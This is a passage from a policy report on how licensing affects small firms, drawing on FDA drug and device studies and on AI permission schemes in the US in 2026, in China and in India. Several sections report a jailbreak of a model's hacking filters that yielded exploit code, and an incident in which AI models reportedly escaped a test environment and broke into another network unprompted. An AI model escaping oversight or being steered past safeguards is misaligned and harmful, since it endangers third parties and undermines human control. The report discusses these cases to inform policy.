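where *s* is its uncertainty at the start and *σ²* measures how noisy the evidence is. Suppose *σ²* is 1, with time in years. For a firm the regulator knows well, the only uncertainty is about the drug, and *s* is 1. For an unknown firm, the regulator is also unsure how careful the firm is, and *s* is 2. Getting the uncertainty down to 0.5 then takes one year for the familiar firm and 18 months for the unknown one. (In the full model the regulator has no fixed target like this, but the unknown firm waits longer for the same reason.) Large firms submit more drugs, so the regulator knows them better. Carpenter shows that a familiar firm can get a faster approval than an unknown one even if its safety record is slightly worse than average.

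Firms that enter a market early also gain, because the regulator approves their products faster. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease with no treatment, and the first drug works for 60,000 of them. A second drug that works for 80% of patients would help 32,000 of the remaining 40,000. The second drug is better, but fewer patients without a working treatment are demanding it, so the regulator takes longer to approve it. This favours large firms if they can afford to enter new markets sooner.

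An advantage for large firms is therefore not proof of capture, and the cause affects what a government should do. Stricter lobbying rules won't help a start-up whose problem is that reviewers have never heard of it. The model may also understate the advantage, because it takes the flow of applications as given and so leaves out small firms that never apply because they expect a long wait.

### The evidence from drugs

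Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American drug companies' research productivity with the trend in Britain. FDA regulation caused "devastating" falls in productivity at American firms that spent less on research. The largest firms apparently benefited overall, because weaker competition increased their sales. As with Peltzman's comparison, this one probably understates the American losses, because Britain had safety reviews of its own.

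Other studies looked at how fast the FDA decides. *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (Olson, 1997) examined drugs that the agency reviewed between 1990 and 1992. After allowing for differences between the drugs, it found that firms that did more research relative to their size and were less diversified got faster decisions. *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* (Olson, 2002) adds that larger firms and those with more FDA experience also got faster decisions.

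Olson thinks reviewers treat these traits as clues about the quality of an application. This can be fair, since it makes sense to spend less time checking applications from research-intensive firms if those firms send in better ones. But a careful newcomer then waits longer because the regulator knows less about it.

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested several explanations on 766 drugs submitted from 1979 onwards. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from companies with over $13.4 billion in sales, compared with 15% of those from small companies. Most earlier studies had covered only drugs that were eventually approved. Including unapproved drugs more than doubled the estimated effect of firm size.

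They found that the FDA's familiarity with large firms explained 30–55% of those firms' advantage. Lobbying explained much less, and its apparent effect disappeared in nearly every test once they accounted for how many drugs a firm had submitted before. Foreign firms, which cannot donate to American election campaigns, got decisions about two months faster than American ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the industry had captured the regulator.

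This is decent evidence against the idea that big companies simply buy quick approvals, but weaker evidence against capture in general. Carpenter and colleagues had lobbying figures only for the late 1990s and had to apply them to the whole period. They also acknowledge that large firms might use their influence earlier, by shaping the rules that lead other firms to abandon drugs before applying.

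### The evidence from medical devices

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first medical device of a new kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in FDA review than later ones. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approvals were much faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines.

This is probably because drug trials follow a familiar pattern, while with a new device the firm and the FDA may both be unsure what evidence would be convincing. The pioneer pays to settle that question, which spares its competitors the expense. Frontier AI is closer to devices, because there is no settled way to test whether a model is safe.

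The extra delay may discourage small firms from going first. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which reports an earlier version of the study, firms short of money made up a 25–52% smaller share of pioneers than of followers. This fits the worked example on waiting, but such firms might avoid going first for other reasons, such as the cost of teaching doctors to use an unfamiliar device.

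Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, provides a more direct test by asking what happened when the FDA made a licence easier to get. The agency sometimes moves a type of device from class III to class II, which replaces full premarket approval with the much lighter 510(k) route. By one estimate, this cuts the average cost to a firm from $75 million to $24 million. Compared with similar devices whose class stayed the same:

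- Entry by firms with no approved devices rose tenfold.
- Entry by firms that already had other approved devices rose fourfold.
- Patent filings rose by 200%, and innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms.
- Prices for procedures using the devices fell by 40% in one hospital system.
- Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly.

These results are strong evidence that expensive approval keeps small firms out. They are much weaker evidence that a regulator could safely loosen the rules for an unfamiliar technology, because the FDA chose devices whose risks it already understood from years of use.

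Rogers also looked at devices that moved from class II to class I, where most need no review. Entry by new firms tripled, entry by established firms didn't change, and reports of harm fell. Rogers thinks the threat of lawsuits made firms more careful, since FDA approval had partly protected them from being sued. As Shavell's analysis would predict, safety improved most at larger firms, which can't escape a big claim by going bankrupt. This weakens the case for replacing licences with liability to help small firms, because liability deters small firms least.

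### Compliance costs across the American economy

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the smallest firms do not always carry the heaviest compliance burden, as they would if all compliance costs were fixed. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then used wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate how much firms spent on such tasks from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined it.

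The share of wages spent on compliance was highest in firms with around 500 employees, about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of their wages on compliance, mid-sized firms would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to rules that exempt small firms, and the fall to large firms' use of specialists who can do the work more cheaply. They found no sign that officials enforced the rules differently for firms of different sizes.

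A licence could still harm start-ups. The study covers every kind of regulation, whereas a licence for a dangerous product usually has no exemption for small firms. The study also counts only existing firms, so it would miss a rule so expensive that nobody starts a firm, and it leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules. James Bailey and Diana Thomas found that more regulated industries had fewer new firms between 1998 and 2011, and that regulation slowed hiring more in small firms than in large ones. However, industries differ in many other ways that could affect how many people start firms.

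### Small firms that succeed anyway

Drug approval is one of the most expensive licences in the world, yet small companies still invent most new drugs. The IQVIA Institute, part of a health data company, found that small and young drug companies originated 43.5% of the new drugs launched worldwide in 2005–09 and 65% in 2020–24 (58% if drugs launched only in China are excluded). Among drugs that work in a new way, *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022* found that small and medium-sized firms created 49% of those approved in 2011–14 and 62% in 2019–22.

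Large companies have historically bought promising drugs, or the firms that own them, before launch, according to Citeline's *More Small Biotechs Are Launching Drugs On Their Own*, so the company that launches a drug may not have invented it. Small firms developed and launched 40% of new American drugs in 2020, a much higher share than five years earlier. The IQVIA Institute counts 197 new drugs that small firms took through the FDA and launched themselves over a decade. That is about 20 a year, during a period when the FDA typically approved 40 to 50 annually. If small firms invent about 60% of new drugs and launch about 40%, roughly a third of the drugs they invent reach patients through another company. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different years and countries.

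More recent figures suggest that small firms are still doing well. Van Arnum, in *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation*, reports that small and medium-sized companies received about 75% of the 2025 approvals for chemically synthesised drugs. Evaluate's *Biotech Sponsors Dominate 2024 FDA Approvals* puts biotech companies' share of all 2024 approvals at almost two thirds, but large and mid-sized drug companies had just over half the year before, so a single year's share is weak evidence.

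A long review encourages small firms to sell to large ones. Suppose a drug will be worth $300 million when the regulator approves it in two years. Today it is worth $257 million to a large company that discounts future income at 8% a year, and $178 million to the start-up that invented it, which discounts at 30%. Both would gain from a sale at $220 million. If the review took one year, the drug would be worth $278 million to the large company and $231 million to the start-up, so they would gain less from a sale. But start-ups may also sell because large companies have factories and sales staff, and software start-ups often sell to bigger firms even though they need no licence. Sales of start-ups therefore suggest that incumbents have an advantage, but the licence may not have created it.

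A licence can even help an unknown firm. A hospital choosing between two programs that detect sepsis, one from a famous company and one from an unknown ten-person firm, might pick the famous company's. If a regulator has tested both, the hospital has less reason to care who made them. The confidence that Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff describe therefore helps unknown firms most. If Grennan and Town are right that the stent market would shrink without testing, removing the licence might not have helped small stent makers.

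New companies have also entered nuclear power and spaceflight. NuScale won approval for its reactor designs, and TerraPower has a construction permit. SpaceX, which was founded in 2002 and needs an FAA licence for each commercial launch, now launches far more rockets than the established companies it once competed with for contracts.

None of these firms was a typical start-up, though. NuScale had hundreds of millions of dollars of government support and a large engineering company, Fluor, as its main investor. Bill Gates co-founded TerraPower, and SpaceX had Elon Musk's fortune at the start and NASA contracts later. Their success shows that a strict licence doesn't keep out newcomers with rich backers, but nobody can count the firms with less money that it may have kept out.

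### Does any of this matter for frontier AI?

One common answer is that a licence can't exclude small firms from frontier AI because training costs already do. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, notes that AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, which tends to favour a few large firms. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations costs about $700 million. A $50 million licence would add 7%, which is unlikely to stop anyone who can raise $700 million.

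This is convincing only for the leading companies. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, a model as capable as the $700 million one would cost about $19 million to train two years later. The $50 million licence would then cost more than two and a half times as much as the training. The licence could therefore prevent other companies from catching up and selling an equivalent model for less, while hardly affecting the leaders.

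Specialised developers are in a similar position. A chemistry company might take a model with published weights and spend $2 million adapting it to design catalysts. If the adapted model needed its own full licence, the licence would cost 25 times as much as the adaptation.

Developers that publish their models' weights may earn less from each model to cover the cost of a licence, because other companies can run the models without paying them. They also can't meet conditions such as watching for dangerous users or withdrawing a faulty model. Such conditions would favour companies that keep their weights private, which are the companies now setting up an industry standards body.

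If a model could help someone make a virus, being unable to withdraw it is a serious danger, even if the people who say so benefit from the conditions. But this argument applies only to dangerous models. A regulator can avoid much of the harm to competition by testing for dangerous abilities and exempting models without them from the conditions, including those with published weights. The chemistry company would then have to show only that its changes had not added a dangerous ability.

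*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a British regulator that would oversee only the most advanced AI development, so most small firms would never deal with it. But if "most advanced" comes to mean only the newest models, cheaper ones that are still dangerous will fall outside the rules. Including them would be safer, but the regulator would then oversee more small firms. No choice of scope avoids this conflict, so the regulator also has to make the licence cheaper to get.

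### Remedies for small firms

Fee waivers are easy to introduce but usually don't help much, because producing the evidence for an application costs far more than the fee. The FDA waives the fee on the first drug application from a company with fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, but the company still has to pay for its trials.

Size thresholds save small firms much more because they remove the requirement altogether, but they also discourage growth. French firms take on several extra duties when they reach 50 employees, and there is a clear bulge in the number of firms just below that size. Phasing in the duties as firms grow would reduce this effect. A bigger objection is that a virus is just as deadly if a small firm helped to make it. It therefore makes sense to reduce fees and paperwork for small firms, but not to exempt them from the safety tests.

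Shared testing facilities would let developers split fixed costs. Suppose a good laboratory for testing whether models can help make biological weapons costs $30 million a year to run. If 15 developers share it equally, each pays $2 million. For a firm with $50 million in sales, that cuts the cost from 60% of sales to 4%. For a firm with $10 billion in sales, it cuts the cost from 0.3% to 0.02%. The facility would need a fair way to allocate its time, or the largest customers might fill it just before a rival's launch. It would also need to keep each developer's secrets from the others. A flaw in its tests would affect every model tested there.

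Published precedents make some of the incumbents' experience available to everyone. Smith School of Business reports that approvals were about 40% (6.1 months) faster after FDA issued guidance on nine devices. Published refusals also let firms learn from others' mistakes. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* says that the agency began publishing the rejection letters it sends to drug companies in September 2025.

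AI regulators would have to keep their exact test questions secret, along with any details that could help attackers. They could still publish the kinds of evidence they accepted, the standard they applied and their reasons for refusing licences. Polidoro's findings also suggest a risk that each approved product adds to what the regulator expects from the next one. Any increase in the standard should be deliberate and apply to products already approved as well.

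Equal deadlines should help firms that reviewers don't know, if reviewers spend longer on their applications. The American reform of 1992, which gave the FDA deadlines in exchange for industry fees, offers a test. Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, found that the FDA became less responsive to differences between firms after the reform. Olson (2002) found that among drugs approved from 1993 to 1995, a firm's size and experience no longer affected the speed of review, and only foreign firms still had an advantage.

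Carpenter and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because the advantage from previous submissions fell by half after 1992 but the advantage from size barely changed. Their sample covers more years and includes drugs that the FDA didn't approve, while Olson's includes only approved ones. This matters because a regulator can meet a deadline by refusing unfamiliar firms' applications, and a study of approved drugs would miss those refusals. The deadlines probably reduced the advantage of being well known without removing the other advantages of being large.

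Each month of waiting costs a start-up more than a large incumbent, even when both face the same deadline. Reviewing evidence in stages would let a hopeless application fail before the firm has spent all its money, and allowing limited sales of low-risk products during the review would bring in some income.

### Detecting an incumbent advantage

A regulator can look for several patterns, though each has possible innocent explanations.

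| What to measure | Sign of an incumbent advantage | Other explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision, including refused and withdrawn applications | First-time applicants wait longer for similar products | Their applications are less complete |
| Total compliance cost as a share of development cost | The share is much higher for small firms | They make riskier products |
| Share of applications from new firms | It falls after licensing begins | Development has become more expensive |
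| When small firms sell their products | Most sell during the review, few after approval | Buyers want to plan their own launch early |
| Number of firms near a size threshold | Many sit just below it | Some firms under-report their size |
| Market share of exempt older products | It stays high for many years | The older products work well |

Another check is to compare the safety of approved products. If the regulator demands more from unknown firms than from familiar ones, the unknown firms' products should be safer on average. If their products cause about as much harm as incumbents' products in similar uses, the extra scrutiny may be justified.

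These comparisons need many applications. They might work for drugs, but if only six companies apply to release frontier models in a year, one slow review could change every average. The regulator could instead test its own reviewers by giving two teams the same past application, once under a well-known company's name and once under an invented one. If reviewers who see the invented name ask for many more tests, across several applications, the name is probably the reason.

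## How AI permission schemes have worked so far

China, India and the United States have all tried to control the release of AI models in advance. China has had a published process since 2023. India announced a permission rule in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later. In 2026 the American government held back models from two companies, although Congress had passed no law to license AI.

### The United States in 2026

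In the United States, events began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Commerce Department already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In May it signed more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.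 The order said this part of it could not be used to create a mandatory licence.

Earlier drafts of Trump's AI executive order set a 90-day period, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary, while others pushed to make it mandatory. The LessWrong commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* welcomed the cut because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

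A week later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

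On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved organisations. There were about 100 of them, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

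Officials finished the voluntary review framework around 1 August, showed it to a group of companies on 4 August and declined to publish it. The government reviewed GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

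The August framework was still unpublished in mid-August, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In October the White House and some leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. By late October a task force led by Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

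### The security case

Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of filters, so a general way past those filters would have given anyone with an account the same ability. On 12 June officials knew that the filters had failed at least once, but they probably did not know how badly.

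A short suspension can be reasonable in that position. Suppose switching off a model for a week costs its users $200 million, and a general way past the filters would let attackers do $20 billion of damage in that week. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of a problem that serious is more than 1%. But the argument gets weaker with each day that officials have had to find out how serious the problem is, and Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks.

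The administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 denied attackers very little, because they could have used one of the other models.

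Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that dozens of cybersecurity leaders had questioned the government's case within days of the order. In hindsight, the suspension looks like a false refusal, though it may have been a defensible guess on the first day. The obvious check was to try the same task on other models, which should have taken far less than 18 days.

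Anthropic responded by training a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. Five senators described the incident in a letter to the administration, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They added that the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the safeguards on American models were too restrictive. The incident is a good reason to test models before release, but also a reason not to judge safeguards only by how much they block.

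### Was it a licence?

The export order created a licensing requirement. Giving a foreign national access to Fable 5 without a licence would have been unlawful, and the Commerce Department could refuse to grant one. The requirement was unusual because it covered two products from one company and came into force after their release.

The GPT-5.6 release is harder to classify. When Axios reported in July that OpenAI had a "green light", a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). At least three of Biber and Ruhl's six elements of a permit were missing: no statute provided for the permission, no statute made the release unlawful without it, and OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge in court.

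The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the executive order as setting up an involuntary approval system. An analyst at Georgetown University, quoted by 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, calls the scheme "soft compliance" and doubts that a company could refuse once the White House considered its model a security risk.

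The timing supports the critics. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce had forced a rival's models off the market, and made clear it would have preferred an open launch. But developers had let the government test their models long before June, and nobody has produced evidence of an explicit threat to OpenAI. Only a developer refusing and releasing its model anyway would settle the question, and no leading American developer is known to have tried.

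The critics are probably right about the practical effect on large American companies. But the scheme is much weaker against a developer that is willing to displease the White House. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

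### What was missing from the process

| | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A 2018 export-control law, on a disputed reading | None given | An executive order that cannot compel developers |
| Criteria | An undisclosed security concern | Unpublished | A classified threshold and undefined terms |
| Evidence | Amazon's report, then tests by Anthropic and CAISI | Tests by CAISI | Government access to the model |
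| Deadline for a decision | None | None | None known, though access lasts at most 30 days |
| Appeal | No published route, though a customer sued | None | None known, and the order creates no enforceable rights |

#### Legal basis

An article in Just Security argued that the administration could lawfully require approval for AI models only if an existing statute or a new act of Congress gave it the power. In June, the Commerce Department relied on export-control law. The law firm Mayer Brown explains why this was new in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

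One problem with Commerce's order is that it treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only a model's weights. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. It had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Part of the order also rested on a rule about foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

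A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, which may have left the court with little to decide.

#### Criteria and evidence

The licence requirement for Mythos 5 ended first for organisations on Lutnick's list, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". According to GovConWire, the department did not explain how it chose them. A hospital left off the list therefore couldn't tell whether it had been excluded because of weak security or a lack of contacts.

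The August framework does not solve this. It defines a covered model as a closed one (whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). But it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The executive order's classified threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help an amateur make a virus might fall below it.

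The senators asked how officials would tell a narrow way past a model's safeguards from a capability that is too dangerous to release. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on four things:

- how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill it takes to use
- how easy it is to find.

Amazon's method would apparently have scored low on the first of these, since weaker models could do the same work. A public scale would have given Commerce and Anthropic something specific to argue about in June. Anthropic drafted the scale with other companies after its models had been shut down, so someone who doesn't sell AI models should set the score at which a model has to be withdrawn.

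#### Deadlines and appeal

The government moved quickly by the standards of other licences. It partly restored Mythos 5 in 14 days and cleared Fable 5 in 18 days, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for 18 months. But the government had only two companies to deal with and gave them its full attention. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6.

Under the executive order, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, but the order does not require a decision by the end of that period. It also sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and public release, which is when GPT-5.6 was held up.

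Developers also have no single official to hold responsible. The NSA sets the threshold, CAISI ran the tests on GPT-5.6, two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, and Commerce controls exports. 高 reports that three senior officials were jointly leading the work in August, with no department in charge overall.

Ordinary appeals were also unavailable, because the 2018 export-control law exempts decisions under it from the usual rules on judicial review. Courts can still hear claims that an agency has exceeded its powers. The senators asked the administration to explain how a company could get notice of a restriction, submit technical evidence and have the decision reconsidered. These protections matter most when officials may have other reasons to punish a company. The Center for American Progress points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since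 February. The dispute doesn't show that the June order was retaliation, but published reasons would have made that suspicion much easier to test.

### Who saw the rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the government finished it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). More than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, then attended the meeting on 4 August. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most smaller developers were not invited.

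On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories and could lead to regulatory capture. The signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accept that the government may need to keep some parts secret.

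Secrecy about the threshold probably helps the companies already involved. Suppose a start-up is about to spend $50 million on a model that finds software flaws. OpenAI can guess where the threshold lies because officials have already assessed its models. The start-up can't, so it doesn't know whether to plan for an extra month before launch or what security its offices will need. The order lets it ask the government whether its model is covered, but it has to ask without knowing the terms. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies may stay out of the scheme for this reason, which would also leave the government knowing less about their models.

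The complaint is weaker for open-source developers. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights, were at the meeting. The framework also exempts open models, so their developers avoid the delay that OpenAI and Anthropic face. This exemption may be good for competition, but it is hard to defend on security grounds, since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. The framework was never going to cover Chinese open models such as Kimi K3, as a lobbyist told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

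The need to keep exact test questions secret does not justify hiding the timetable, the officials responsible, the security rules or how to complain. The White House never classified the framework, and an official said only that unclassified documents need not be broadcast to everyone.

### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the Chinese public. Companies that use AI only internally, and researchers who don't offer it to the public, are exempt.

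China's filing procedure is a licence in the sense used here, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, suggests mere registration because it means putting something on record. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, can withhold the filing, and a service that needs one can't lawfully open to the public without it.

A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out what applicants must test. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of people's privacy or copyright. The company can test its own service or hire someone else to do it. The main pass marks are:

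| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row is sensible, and other regulators could copy it, because it stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. A national standard with similar requirements replaced this one in November 2025.

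These tests measure common faults well. A service that gave acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% mark on 1,000 questions. But the tests, like the test sets that Kaur examined, are far too small to detect rare catastrophes. A model that gave out instructions for a weapon once in every 10,000 answers would have a 90% chance of answering 1,000 questions without doing so, and one bad answer wouldn't fail it anyway. China's system mainly controls what chatbots tell the public, especially about politics, so its record is little evidence of whether licensing can prevent an AI-assisted attack.

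Officials also run their own tests. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that the regulator's local offices were putting large sets of questions to companies' models, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. Although the pass marks were published, the company had to ask its peers for advice and guess what to change. It passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

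The *Interim Measures* set no deadline for the security assessment. The first approvals came quickly, and Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect. But Baidu was one of China's largest technology companies and had been testing the chatbot with invited users since March.

According to the regulator's announcements, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and 611 had by 1 November 2025. Completed filings averaged about 20 a month during 2024 and 31 a month in the first ten months of 2025. The regulator doesn't publish how many filings failed or were abandoned, so these figures can't show how strict it is.

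#### The effect on small developers

Small companies can use a simpler process. If an app only calls a model that has already been through the full process, its developer can usually register with a local office instead of completing the full assessment. By November 2025, developers had registered 306 apps and features this way. The model's developer pays for most of the evidence once, and many small firms can then rely on that evidence.

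The filing scheme also makes small firms depend on the companies whose models have passed. Under the 2024 standard, a public service built on someone else's model has to use one that has completed the filing, which rules out foreign models that haven't. A firm that trains its own model faces the full set of tests, which cost nearly the same whatever the firm's size. For example, the standard requires a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, however many users the service has.

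The hundreds of approvals show that the system has not limited the market to a few large companies, and young companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have become leading developers under it. But nobody can count the start-ups that the process discouraged. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company can develop a model, or sell it abroad, without waiting for approval.

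### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users. The advisory came about a week after Google's Gemini angered ministers with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

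The advisory gave platforms 15 days to report what they had done to comply. But it did not explain how to apply for permission, what evidence to submit, who would decide or how long a decision would take. "Unreliable" could describe every language model, since all make mistakes. The ministry cited existing rules on the duties of online platforms, but lawyers doubted that these gave it the power to require permission for AI models.

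Indian start-ups objected immediately. On 4 March the junior minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. The advisory contained no such exemption, so start-ups had to decide whether to trust a post that the ministry could later disown.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement. Platforms still had to warn users that the output of such models might be unreliable, but they could do this without waiting for approval.

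## Designing a licence for frontier AI

American proposals to license AI predate all of these schemes. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. The political mood has since changed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

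In 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a less demanding bill, which would require developers to submit models for federal testing and fine them at least $1 million for each day they deploy a model without complying. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a requirement to take part in the tests, not to pass them. The bill's text on Congress.wiki defers licensing to a later plan based on the test results.

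In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell examined whether approval regulation suits frontier models and found several places where it fits badly. The product is hard to define because a model, unlike a drug, changes with each round of training or new tool. Nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone estimate their odds, and the harm can spread far beyond the customer. One firm may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so it isn't obvious who should apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, but thought regulators should first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

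Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposed two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment, followed by monitoring. Salvador named five difficulties: developers might deploy without permission, regulators would have to define "ready", tests might be unreliable, safe models would need a way to leave the process early, and the process could become too expensive.

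### When permission should be required

A developer can do harm with a model long before the public can use it. Salvador's two gates do not cover the period in between, when only the developer's staff have the model.

| Permission needed before | Evidence available | Harms that a later gate would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Security plans, planned compute, results from smaller models | Theft of the weights during training, and escapes during testing |
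| Internal use | Tests of the trained model | Sabotage or serious mistakes by a model working on the company's own systems |
| Public release | Tests of the safeguards, and a record of internal use | Misuse by customers, and permanent loss of control over published weights |

Before training, the regulator has no model to test, so it would have to guess what dangerous abilities the model will have. But it can judge whether the developer could keep a dangerous model secure. In the July incident, OpenAI's models escaped while the company was testing them, so even an approval requirement before internal use could have come too late. An earlier check on the test environment might have helped.

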